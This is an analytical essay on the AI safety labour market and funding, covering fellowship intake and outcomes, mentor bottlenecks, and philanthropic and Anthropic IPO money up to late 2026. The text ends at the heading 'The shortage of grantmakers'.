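Critics asked why organisations that valued staff so highly weren't hiring faster. Peter Hurford of the research group Rethink Priorities, commenting on 80,000 Hours' *Survey of EA org leaders about what skills and experience* (2018), wrote that he had more strong applicants than he could take, because he was limited by money, management capacity and the risks of growing too fast. 80,000 Hours replied in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* that leaders had put a price on people they had already found, trained and come to trust, while a new hire would still have to go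 through that process and might not work out.

A later post, 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, adds that small differences between candidates can greatly change how much they are worth to an organisation. Suppose each new employee takes up $100,000 of a manager's time a year. Someone who produces $150,000 of value then contributes a net $50,000, while someone who produces $110,000 contributes only $10,000. The better candidate produces 36% more but is worth five times as much to the organisation, which may prefer to leave the job unfilled if it can't find someone that good.

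A strong applicant's value to the field also depends on what the runner-up does next. Another commenter on the 2018 survey imagined one candidate who would add $500,000 a year and a second who would add $400,000. Hiring the first adds close to the full $500,000 to the world if the second finds equally useful work elsewhere, but only $100,000 if the second stays unemployed. The commenter had come to think that a runner-up for a junior post would probably be out of work for a long time, or stay in an ordinary job and donate far less than these sums.

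*After one year of applying for EA jobs*, a pseudonymous post from February 2019, describes 20 applications that took seven to eight weeks of full-time work and led to no offer. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. The post got a lot of attention because readers had understood "talent-constrained" to mean that organisations would welcome capable people. None of the applications was for a technical AI safety job, so the case shows that generalist jobs were hard to get, but not that safety researchers were plentiful.

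In March 2019, *EA is vetting-constrained* argued that the movement had money and people but lacked grantmakers with time to judge new projects. One start-up had approached four funders, and three deferred to the fourth, which kept postponing its decision. The manager of another fund replied that it had time to spare and had received fewer applications than expected. About a quarter of those applications were good enough to fund, and about half clearly weren't. The manager thought people in that fund's area mostly needed mentoring and encouragement to start projects.

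In *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* (May 2019), Jon Behar proposed calling an organisation talent-constrained only if it can't find the people it needs "despite offering competitive compensation". He suspected that many talent gaps were really funding gaps, because nonprofits often pay well below the market. This is the point of the hiring model. His definition makes claims easier to check than the 2015 one does, because outsiders can look up pay but not how much progress a worker would bring.

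80,000 Hours had already changed its language by then. In November 2018, its *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* recommended naming the skill in short supply. For AI, it listed machine-learning researchers who understand safety and could define new lines of work, people who can run small nonprofits or institutes, strategy researchers, and policy experts who could work in government. In April 2019, 80,000 Hours put notices on its older articles saying that they might mislead. *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* reopened the argument in July 2025.

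### Tests an outsider can apply

Outsiders can't observe how many qualified people would accept a job at each level of pay, so they have to rely on indirect signs, all of which can mislead.

Posts that stay open for many months suggest a shortage of people, but only if the pay is good compared with what candidates could earn elsewhere. A London employer that offers £100,000 for work that pays £250,000 at Anthropic learns little about how many people could do it. A post may also stay open because almost nobody meets the requirements, as when an employer wants a leading researcher who is also an experienced manager and knows the whole field. Vacancies don't reveal shortages of money, since an organisation doesn't advertise a post it can't afford. It helps to ask how many offers the employer made and why people declined them. If three good candidates turned the job down over pay, the employer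 is short of money.

The number of applicants whom selectors thought good enough but could not take is better evidence of surplus talent than the acceptance rate, which mostly reflects how many people applied. Suppose a fellowship has 1,500 applicants, 10 mentors and room for 3 fellows per mentor. It accepts 30 people, or 2%, whether 100 applicants were qualified and it turned away 70 of them for lack of mentors, or only 30 were qualified and it took them all. Repeat applications lower the rate further. If 500 people each apply to 5 programmes with 25 places each, the programmes accept 5% of applications, but 25% of the people can get a place. 80,000 Hours estimates that employers typically accept 1 to 10% of applicants, so even an employer that accepted three times the usual share would reject most of them.

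Unspent money is some evidence that an organisation or funder can't find enough good people or projects, but there are other possible reasons for it. A nonprofit that spends $5 million a year and has $5 million in the bank may be keeping a year's reserve, and a funder may be saving for a time when it expects better opportunities. Some of the money may already be promised to other projects, or come with conditions on its use. Even when money set aside for salaries is left over, like the $3.75 million in the model, the reason could be that the pay is too low. An outsider should compare what the organisation planned to spend on new staff with what it spent, and ask about the difference.

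When funders refuse good projects for lack of money, more money would clearly help. But a refusal doesn't show that a project was good. Applicants nearly always think their projects deserve support, and a funder with enough money for 20 projects has to refuse the twenty-first whatever its quality. The test is how much worse the next ten projects are than the last few the funder accepted. Funders could help others judge this by publishing what they would have supported with 20% more money. The number of refusals can also understate a shortage of money, because people who expect a refusal don't apply.

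Rising wages suggest that employers want more people than they can find. In AI safety, however, wages can also rise because a frontier company raises its offers to capabilities researchers. Safety nonprofits then have to pay more to keep their staff, which makes money tighter even though the number of safety researchers hasn't changed. Wage comparisons also have to use the same job at the same grade. Flat wages don't rule out a shortage either. Some leaders in the 2017 survey said they avoided raising pay because existing staff would resent newcomers who earned more or because donors might disapprove, and one faced limits set by an institution.

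### Why the answer changes with the role, the employer and the year

An average across all posts would hide the difference between junior and senior hiring. The same organisation can have hundreds of applicants for a junior post and nobody suitable to lead a team. A commenter on *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* thought that organisations would hire almost everyone who met their standard for senior roles, but had far more good junior applicants than they could supervise. Behar points out that low pay makes this imbalance worse, because experienced people give up more income and are more likely to have children and mortgages.

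The tighter limit can also differ between employers. *Constraints on effective altruism* describes two organisations with ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable. The other has less than $1 million, which barely covers its current costs, and several suitable people would like to join. In a survey, the first would name talent as its tighter limit and the second would name money. If their work is similar, moving money from the first to the second would help without increasing total funding. Pay rules may prevent government institutes from matching company salaries even when they have money left, so they can be short of people for years.

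Whether talent or money is scarcer also changes over time, because a donor can double a budget in a day but a researcher takes years to train. If the organisation in the model suddenly had $20 million, it could afford 80 researchers at $250,000 each. With 25 qualified candidates now and 25% more each year, filling those posts would take more than five years. 80,000 Hours describes something similar after 2014, when large new funders raised demand for certain skills faster than people could acquire them. By late 2018, some posts that had been hard to fill two years earlier attracted so many good applicants that employers couldn't tell which were best. Students choosing a degree therefore need to know what will be scarce in five or ten years, rather than this year's shortage, which is what matters to a donor.

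Sometimes neither people nor money is the limit. If an organisation has *m* managers who can each supervise *k* researchers, then

researchers hired = the smallest of *B* ÷ *w*, *N*(*w*) and *m* × *k*.

The organisation in the example has 5 managers who can each supervise 4 researchers, so it hires only 20. It has $5 million left over and turns away 5 qualified people. The未spent money alone would suggest a shortage of talent, and the rejected applicants alone would suggest a shortage of money, but the limit is the number of managers. A sixth manager would allow up to four more hires, which is more than a donation would allow unless it helped to find that manager. Some projects instead lack research compute, office space or permission to study a company's models.

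Looking at several signs together is therefore safer. The table shows roughly what an outsider should expect under each kind of shortage.

| What is scarce | Posts at competitive pay | Qualified applicants turned away | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified researchers | Stay open | Few | Left over |
| Money | Fill quickly, or employers never create them | Many | All spent |
| Managers or mentors | Junior posts fill quickly, senior ones stay open | Many juniors | Left over |
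| Grantmakers' time | New organisations can't create them | Many | Left over at funders, short at new organisations |

Unspent money in the same place where talented applicants are rejected is the clearest sign of a third shortage, that of managers and grantmakers. Training more junior researchers would not relieve this shortage, even though it could be called a shortage of talent, and would leave more people waiting for the managers' time.

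## Evidence on the supply of safety researchers

Based on programme numbers, fellowships will probably train more people in 2026 than the whole field of technical safety research employs. Yet employers say, mostly in interviews, that they can't find enough experienced researchers.

### From application to fellowship

MATS, the largest technical safety fellowship, received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026. It considered about 600 people in the last stage and made offers to about 120, which is 5.5% of all applicants and 20% of those in the last stage.

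A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then scored the rest, and those who advanced applied to particular mentors, who ranked them. For empirical research, which mostly means experiments on AI models, the score was

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

MATS multiplied an applicant's research mark by 0.85 if their experience was in a field adjacent to the work they applied for, and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one. On a ten-point scale, a physicist with a 9 for research in a distant field would get 5.4, less than a newcomer with a 6 for directly relevant work. This discount is understandable for a 12-week programme, but it works against experienced people from other fields, whom employers say they need.

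Sources disagree about how selective other programmes are. One review found that many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) cites a guide that gives acceptance rates of 3 to 10% for selective full-time programmes, about 20% for part-time remote ones and 1.6% for Anthropic's fellowship. Acceptance rates don't show how many good applicants the programmes turned away. The 480 people who reached MATS's last stage without getting an offer are a closer estimate, but MATS advanced the top 600 by score rather than everyone above a fixed standard, so some of the 480 may not have been good enough.

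Many fellowships also accept fewer people than they have room for. They may lack qualified applicants, or applicants may not suit the mentors who have places. Staff may also overlook good people because they have thousands of applications and only a few minutes for each. A programme could find out by filling its spare places with randomly chosen applicants from just below its cut-off, then checking whether mentors rate those fellows lower than the rest.

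About 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should graduate from research programmes in 2026, but the number of different people is smaller. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes and found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. If each of those people took two places, 2,250 places would go to about 1,850 people, though some would take their two places in different years.

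### What happens after a fellowship

Safety organisations can't be hiring most fellowship graduates as researchers. If the field has about 1,500 technical FTEs and grows by 21 to 26% a year, it adds 315 to 390 posts a year. If another 10% of researchers leave each year, there are 465 to 540 openings, or roughly one for every four or five graduates, and some of those go to people who never did a fellowship. The gap between graduates and openings is large, although the growth rate comes from listed organisations and there could be more jobs elsewhere.

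Yet MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and that 10% founded organisations. If 80% of this year's fellows across all programmes went on to work on safety full time, 1,600 to 2,000 people would join the field in one year, more than doubling it. MATS is more prestigious than most programmes and may place its fellows better, and its earlier cohorts had less competition for jobs. But much of the difference probably comes from who answers alumni surveys and what counts as working on safety.

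In the 2024 survey behind *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 78% of 72 respondents were doing alignment research. This included 49% of respondents who were working or interning on alignment or control and 29% who were doing independent research. An independent researcher may have a good grant or be living on savings while looking for a job. One respondent was working on a project at AI Safety Camp, another training programme.

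Only 46% of the alumni replied, which means MATS contacted about 156 people. Of those who replied, 56 (78%) were doing alignment research. The share among all the alumni contacted could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents were doing it, to 90%, if all of them were. It is probably below 78%, because people who have left the field have less reason to answer.

A 2025 survey of MATS alumni had 123 respondents, and MATS warns that they were mostly engaged and successful alumni. The results are also inconsistent. The table of outcomes by cohort implies that about 95% of the 106 people in it worked at AI safety organisations and 81% at frontier companies. Some people could belong in both columns, such as members of a company's safety team, but probably not enough to explain these figures. The text beside the table gives a range of 50 to 80% or more for work at safety nonprofits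 or businesses.

*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, a smaller follow-up, reports less favourable results for fellows who stayed for extra months of research. Within five months of finishing, 61% were working full time on AI safety, but only 6% were at technical safety organisations. Another 33% were doing independent research, 22% were taking a PhD and 17% had not found a job. Most had hoped to join a frontier company, but MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join one and did. The percentages fit a group of 18 people, so the 6% is probably one person.

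*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is based on looking fellows up rather than surveying them, so its results don't depend on who replies. It also puts the share who stay in AI safety at around 80%, but its author produced the figure quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement, without a formal definition of safety work. About 4.5% of the fellows, roughly 30 people, worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams.

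A fall in the ratio of capabilities staff to safety researchers is a very weak test of whether a fellowship does any good. Defenders of fellowships sometimes argue that even a programme that sent half its graduates into capabilities would help, because safety is the smaller field. Adding 500 people to each side would lower the ratio from 14:1 (20,900 to 1,500) to 11:1 (21,400 to 2,000). But the ratio would fall slightly even if 13 people joined capabilities for every one who joined safety.

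Many fellows now do further training before looking for a permanent job. According to Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, about 70% of its recent fellows went on to funded extensions of up to six months. Larkin reports that MATS has started a salaried residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 people a year. These fellows count as still in the field, but nobody yet knows whether the field has permanent jobs for them.

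None of these figures show how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. MATS said in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, a 2024 report by yams, Jones and colleagues, that selecting applicants who were "90 percent of the way there" was more reliable than training someone from scratch. Applicants that close to ready might have entered the field without the programme. A programme could estimate its effect by comparing how many fellows and how many narrowly rejected applicants have paid safety jobs two years later.

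### The shortage of senior people

In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. They said talented juniors were entering the field faster than organisations could train them. Organisations were often limited by how much time their senior researchers had for supervision, even when there was money to hire.

These organisations therefore look for people who can work with little supervision from the first day. They rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust, because a bad hire takes up time that senior staff can't spare. Fellowships are important for hiring because a mentor has watched the fellow work for months. Some employers told Teichman that three months was still too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess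 four to five times as many people.

Some large organisations had room for more staff but were limited by internal rules on head count rather than by supervision. Frontier companies also often use their own engineers, who already know the code, to fill jobs putting safety methods into products, so more mentors would not help an outsider get one of those jobs.

The report summarises impressions from interviews and does not count vacancies. MATS mostly trains newcomers and so would have more to gain from a shortage of junior researchers, which makes the report's main finding somewhat more credible.

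*We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI risk, reports that employers struggled most to find people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about the risks. They didn't require years of experience in AI safety, which few people have, and accepted a strong record on similar projects elsewhere. But the organisations had fewer than 50 staff and couldn't match the salaries of large technology companies, so higher pay might attract some of the people they need.

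Experience may matter less outside research. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) concluded from an 80,000 Hours survey of 38 leaders that people don't need ten years of experience to contribute. Several respondents said that one to three years of building relevant skills, plus a course or a fellowship, could be enough. They excluded technical research jobs from this advice, which reduces the apparent conflict with Teichman. They found chiefs of staff, people with policy experience and Mandarin speakers among the hardest to recruit.

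According to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), research managers are scarce because they need some knowledge of safety research and skill at managing people, but most people who care about AI safety would rather do research themselves. It adds that a good research manager needn't be a great researcher, and that project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. *Scaling organisations making AI go well* cites two surveys in which organisations had the most trouble filling senior management and operations posts.

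Experienced people try to enter the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 professionals, averaging 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law and consulting, who called the move their most complicated career change. Part of the reason may be that almost all entry programmes are for researchers, as *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for* argues. That began to change in 2026. Larkin lists a new paid residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders and the M3 fellowship for senior security professionals.

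### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

"Senior" covers several kinds of skill. After 31 interviews in early 2024, yams and colleagues divided safety researchers into three types. Connectors develop new research directions by linking theory to experiments. Iterators run many experiments quickly and use each result to decide what to try next. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

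| Employer | Most wanted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier companies | Iterators, then amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 FTEs | Iterators, then machine-learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 FTEs | Amplifiers, then iterators |
| Funders of independent research | Iterators, then connectors |

Company safety teams wanted iterators because they had a long list of experiments to run. Small organisations had usually formed around one connector's idea and didn't need a second connector. Their founders could do the managing until the organisations reached around 20 people, when they began to need amplifiers.

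Many applicants hoped to become connectors, but few employers wanted connectors without a strong record. One interviewee complained that plenty of people wanted to supply big ideas but few of their ideas were good. The field could therefore have too many inexperienced connectors and too few good ones. Training good connectors is slow because they learn mostly by arguing with experienced researchers, who have little time.

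Amplifiers should be the easiest to find, since other industries train plenty of managers and organisations often successfully hire amplifiers with little background in AI safety. Yet yams and colleagues found that too few were entering the field to meet demand. Recruiters could reduce this shortage fairly quickly, whereas developing more connectors takes years.

### How the number of mentors limits growth

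Let *M*ₜ be the number of mentors in year *t*. If each takes *k* fellows a year, and a share *s* of those fellows become mentors *d* years later, then

*M*ₜ = *M*ₜ₋₁ + *s* × *k* × *M*ₜ₋*d*.

Suppose the field starts with 100 mentors, each mentor takes 2 fellows a year, and one fellow in five becomes a mentor after four years. The number of mentors stays at 100 through year 4, however many people apply. In year 5, the 200 fellows from the first year add 40 mentors, bringing the total to 140. The total reaches 260 in year 8 and in the long run grows by about 22% a year.

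| Change to the example | Long-run growth in mentors per year |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Each mentor takes 4 fellows a year | 34% |
| Fellows can mentor after 2 years | 31% |
| 10% of mentors leave each year | 16% |
| Twice as many people apply | 22% |

The inputs are invented, except for the number of fellows per mentor, which is close to the figure at MATS. MATS had about 1.2 fellows per mentor in summer 2026, so someone who mentored in two rounds would have 2 or 3 a year. Taking 4 fellows speeds up growth only if they learn as much as they would in a smaller group, which Teichman's interviewees would doubt. More applicants could help indirectly if programmes used the larger pool to pick people more likely to become mentors.

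At 2 fellows per mentor, training 2,000 to 2,500 people a year would take 1,000 to 1,250 mentors, or between two thirds and five sixths of all technical safety researchers. Such a large share is unlikely to be mentoring. Many fellows probably get much less supervision than those at MATS, share a mentor with a larger group, or have mentors who don't work mainly on safety.

Research managers can save mentors some time by helping fellows plan and keep projects on schedule. MATS reports that the median mentor in its winter 2023–24 programme said this support let them accomplish 10% more and valued it at $3,000. If each mentor used the extra capacity to take 10% more fellows, growth in the example would rise only from 22% to about 23%. The benefit could be larger if managers also help fellows become independent sooner, but the mentors' estimates don't cover that.

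### What AI agents do to demand for juniors

Teichman's interviewees expected AI agents to reduce demand within two to five years for juniors who mainly carry out other people's plans. Some teams at frontier companies said AI had already "completely changed" their work over three years, and teams were starting to let agents build whole program features.

Senior engineers got much more out of these tools because they could recognise badly designed code and tell the agent how to fix it. Juniors often accepted the code as it was, and someone later had to rewrite it. In that case, AI makes juniors less attractive to hire because an agent can do some of their tasks and a senior colleague still has to check the rest.

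AI could also help people who have good ideas but can't program well. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd of MATS said coding agents had begun to reduce the engineering skill needed for AI research. A newcomer who can choose a good experiment may now be able to run it alone, but one whose main strength is fast programming has lost much of their advantage.

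There is less evidence about what has happened to hiring in 2026 than about what employers expected. When MATS published the interviews, employers still preferred iterators, although most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years. METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's research makes that forecast more plausible, but it isn't evidence of who gets jobs. When a reader asked how well MATS's 2024 report had held up, Teichman said nobody had formally checked. He thought the three types were still useful but that demand was moving from iterators towards connectors.

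Job advertisements would be better evidence than numbers of fellows, which can't settle the question because programmes decide how many people to train a year or more before those people look for work. 80,000 Hours had more than 300 AI safety roles on its job board in September 2025, and someone could compare the experience employers asked for in those advertisements with what they ask for now. The comparison would need to cover the same employers on both dates and separate research jobs from the policy, security and operations posts that make up much of the board.

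### Which research the programmes favour

The projects that fellowships offer affect which skills the next group of researchers will have. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collected the projects and mentor streams listed by MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labelled them by theme in December 2026. Garg regards each project as a bet by senior researchers on what newcomers should work on.

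One guide to fellowship programmes estimates that over 80% of full-time safety researchers do empirical work (experiments with current models), and that most fellowship teams do too. Interpretability has long been a popular area. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" and to support more mentors in governance.

Training programmes for safety researchers now offer a wide choice of topics. The largest shared stream in MATS's *Summer 2026* programme covers AI control (using a model safely even if it might be working against its users), scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks that people can't easily check), models deliberately trained to misbehave, model internals, security and model welfare. MATS also has tracks for theory, policy and computing infrastructure. SPAR, a mentorship programme for newcomers, listed 137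 projects for spring 2026, including one on regulating companies that make synthetic DNA.

Fellowships teach some subjects, such as control and biological risk, that Silva and Oduro rarely found in conference papers. A student who wants to work on control may find a mentor more easily through a fellowship than through a university.

Counting projects by theme can be misleading because a project can belong to several. One SPAR project, which looks for signs of deception inside a model, is labelled alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. Counting projects also gives a stream with ten fellows the same weight as a stream with one. Counting the fellows in each theme, and dividing those with several labels among those themes, would better show where the new researchers are going.

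### Is research judgement the scarce input?

Some people think more fellowships will do little good because the field mainly lacks people who can tell which problems matter. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. Yudkowsky has argued that a brilliant record in a subject with quick feedback doesn't show that someone can do good alignment research, where it is much harder to tell whether a result is useful.

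The argument's premise is that the hardest problems concern future systems that think in ways today's models don't. Experiments on current models are easier to do, publish and fund, so newcomers tend to choose them. Fellowships reinforce this choice when the mentors made it too. A field that grows this way could double its output without getting closer to solving the hardest problems.

A commenter on *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* argued that interpretability researchers mostly look for things they already understand, while a more advanced mind might use concepts that are new to humans. The commenter thought current programmes were training newcomers for the wrong work. They wanted funders to support promising newcomers who tackle the central difficulties independently, even if this took a lot of money from existing research.

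Another commenter replied that the most useful research often begins when someone tries something simple and gets a result they didn't expect. Nobody can plan such results, so it helps to have many people trying different things. This commenter guessed that only 100 to 1,000 people worldwide did interpretability as their main job, too few to have explored most of the possible questions. Other supporters of growth compare AI safety to physics just after relativity, when second-rate physicists could do first-rate work, according to a remark they attribute to Paul Dirac.

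Growth may also be the best way to find people with rare judgement. If one newcomer in a hundred has it, a year's 2,250 fellows include about 22 such people, compared with 2 or 3 among 250. But Yams and colleagues report that recognising a strong connector usually takes weeks of conversation with several experts, so a programme that grows by giving each fellow less time with a mentor could find fewer.

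Teichman's interviewees and the critics both value research taste, the ability to choose promising directions and set priorities, but they disagree about who has it. The interviewees called it perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. Alumni figures can't settle this disagreement, because fellows succeed by impressing mentors, reviewers and employers, whose judgement the critics doubt.

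Evidence that both sides could accept would have to come from research results. Researchers could write down now which findings would count as progress on the hardest problems, then check in a few years who produced them and how those people entered the field. The answer matters more as AI agents take over routine experiments. If experiments take little human effort to run, an extra person to run them adds little, and a newcomer's value depends increasingly on choosing the right ones.

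## Evidence on the supply of money

The main philanthropic funders of AI safety gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion in 2026, more than half of it through Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Coefficient and other large funders say their giving is limited by a shortage of staff rather than money. Small projects and universities may still be short of funding.

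### Less than companies spend in a day?

Air Street Press (2025), which publishes the annual State of AI Report, wrote in October that the 11 major American safety organisations would spend $133 million that year, "less than frontier labs burn in a day". Its summary does not list the organisations or give a calculation for the companies' spending. At $133 million a day, the companies would spend $48.5 billion a year.

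If "burn" means cash lost, as it usually does, the comparison is far off for Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion when it filed to sell shares, so it had used about $10 billion since it began.

The comparison works better for total spending. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin (profit as a share of revenue, leaving out some costs) as 11%. Its costs were therefore at least $15 billion, or about $163 million a day. In 2025, when Anthropic was much smaller, reaching $133 million a day would probably have taken the combined spending of several companies.

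But a company's total spending includes the cost of serving customers, and the 11 organisations do not include company safety teams, universities or anyone outside the United States. The $133 million shows how small American safety nonprofits were in 2025, but it is a poor estimate of global spending on safety research.

### Who pays

The best list of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund, which runs a website where donors fund projects, warns that many of the list's figures are best guesses.

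| Funder | Given in 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own plan |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target it has since removed from its website |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Its own maximum, including other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | Its own plan |
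| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | Grants recommended |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private information |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | Mixed |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

The totals count some money twice, because some of these funders give to one another. The 2026 total also depends on plans that may not work out. Leaving out the OpenAI Foundation and counting only half the amounts for Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis would lower it to about $1.4 billion. Both totals include policy, advocacy and field-building as well as technical research. Even so, funding has grown greatly since 2017, when all donations to the field came to about $9 million, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*.

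Individual donors mostly give through these funds, so adding their donations separately would count the same money twice. For example, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is providing $34 million of SFF's main 2026 round. Donors gave about $7 million through Manifund in the first ten months of the year.

Frontier companies don't publish what they spend on safety. At $1 million to $1.9 million per person, their roughly 200 technical safety researchers would cost $200 million to $380 million a year. Compute for safety research could cost more. If a fifth of Anthropic's $15 billion in quarterly costs were research compute, the 6% of that compute it uses for safety would cost $180 million a quarter, or $720 million a year. On these figures, companies could be spending about as much on safety as all the foundations together, though the one-fifth is only an illustration.

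Known government spending is much smaller. The British AI Security Institute's £66 million and the American centre's $10 million add up to about $98 million a year. Other countries' institutes and ordinary university grants would raise the total, but nobody seems to have added them up.

### Dependence on Coefficient Giving

Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Coefficient provided 72% of the 2025 total in the table, consistent with an older estimate cited by 80,000 Hours that it provided well over half through 2024. It accounts for 54% of the expected 2026 total, or 71% of the lower total. Whether the field has become less dependent on Coefficient therefore depends on whether the other funders give as much as they plan to.

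Some of the alternative funders also rely on Moskovitz's money. He is paying for $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round, almost half, and is one of the funders of Lightcone Commons. If he and Tuna changed their minds about AI safety, several funders would lose money at once. Cutting Coefficient's planned giving by a quarter would remove $250 million, more than Longview hopes to move in the whole year. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, has stopped funding some of Coefficient's smaller causes before.

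Coefficient also avoids some broad categories of projects, partly because of how it wants to position itself, and rejects others that it considers worthwhile but not good enough value. Organisations that do such work can be short of money even while Coefficient has plenty. Some people in the field think the main divide is now between research charities, which have all the money they can use, and groups that lobby for AI laws, which are still short.

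Newer funders cover some of these gaps. Tallinn favours efforts to restrict AI, such as speed limits and off-switches. Astralis supports work in Asia and Europe and accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, which may matter to groups that criticise those companies.

### New money in 2026

Anthropic's stock market listing could eventually provide more money than all existing safety funders combined. The company priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it has promised but not yet issued. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out what the company, its staff and its founders have promised to charity.

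| Promise | Approximate value | When money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, 5% of the company | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable |
| Shares pledged by employees | $23 billion at $95 a share | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Company match for those pledges | $53 billion at $95 a share | Depends on the pledges |
| 80% of the seven founders' shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | Partly after about six months, the rest within a year |

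The first three pledges were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share and about $144 billion a few days later at $87.64. That $12 billion fall is more than six times what the funders in Manifund's list expect to give to AI safety in 2026. The founders' pledges are not legally binding, and the founders haven't decided who will get the money.

Perhaps little of this money will go to safety research. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company does its safety and interpretability research in-house because that work also has commercial value. It says the fund might instead make large donations to traditional nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups of people. Its main example is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

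Anthropic's gifts and pledges so far follow the same pattern. It has committed $200 million to work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to a fellowship that places people at nonprofits to help them use AI, and $50 million to Bay Area charities. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, whose campaigning for AI safeguards counts as non-technical safety work.

Employees seem more likely than the company's fund to support outside safety research, but nobody knows how much they will give to it. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who thinks few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes. But he expects donors who made their money from AI to feel more urgency than earlier donors.

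The most widely cited forecast comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. According to The Next Web, she valued the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion in May. If they gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion. A 1% share of this would give AI safety $370 million a year, and a 5% share would give it $1.85 billion, about as much as the higher total for 2026. There is hardly any evidence about what share will go to safety, which matters more than the exact size of the fortunes.

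The OpenAI Foundation can already make grants, though most of its wealth is a 26% stake in OpenAI. The foundation was worth roughly $130 billion, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. Fortune (2026) reported that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, would lead the foundation's work on "AI resilience", which covers the safety of AI models but also biological threats, cyberattacks and AI's effects on young people. Manifund's figure of $250 million for the foundation therefore probably overstates its support for safety research.

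Government money has grown less. The British institute's Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on alignment, has over £27 million, or about $36 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several foundations, so not all of this is public money. In October the chipmaker NVIDIA promised British safety and security researchers compute that it valued at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, though this can't be used to pay salaries.

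Two US government research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, run AI Forge, a programme that offers university-led teams about $1.5 million each for a year of work on topics such as interpretability and control.

### Money pledged, granted and spent

Pledged money can take years to fund research. The donor has to sell or transfer shares, a funder has to choose projects and pay them, and the projects have to hire people. Many employees use donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors can later recommend gifts to charities. Money can stay there indefinitely because the law requires no yearly payout.

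The amounts a funder plans, approves and pays out can differ widely. The OpenAI Foundation planned to invest more than $1 billion across all its programmes within a year. By late September it had approved over $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million for AI resilience, but by 1 November it had not published a list of those grants.

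Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient committed $352 million in August alone. These figures count each grant in full when Coefficient approves it, but many of the grants last for years. Redwood Research is getting more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three.

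We can estimate what grantees spend by spreading each year's commitments evenly. If every grant lasted two years, with half spent in the year of approval, spending in 2026 would be

(1,000 + 351) ÷ 2 ≈ $676 million.

If every grant lasted three years, research spending in 2026 would be (1,000 + 351 + 168) ÷ 3 ≈ $506 million. Spending that year is therefore probably half to two thirds of the headline figure, and it should keep rising in 2027 even if Coefficient commits no more than it did this year.

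Coefficient's public database is incomplete for 2026. Manifund found only $287 million of grants for that year in the two relevant funds, because entries appear late and some large grants are missing. Anyone who used the database alone would miss most of this year's growth.

### The shortage of grantmakers

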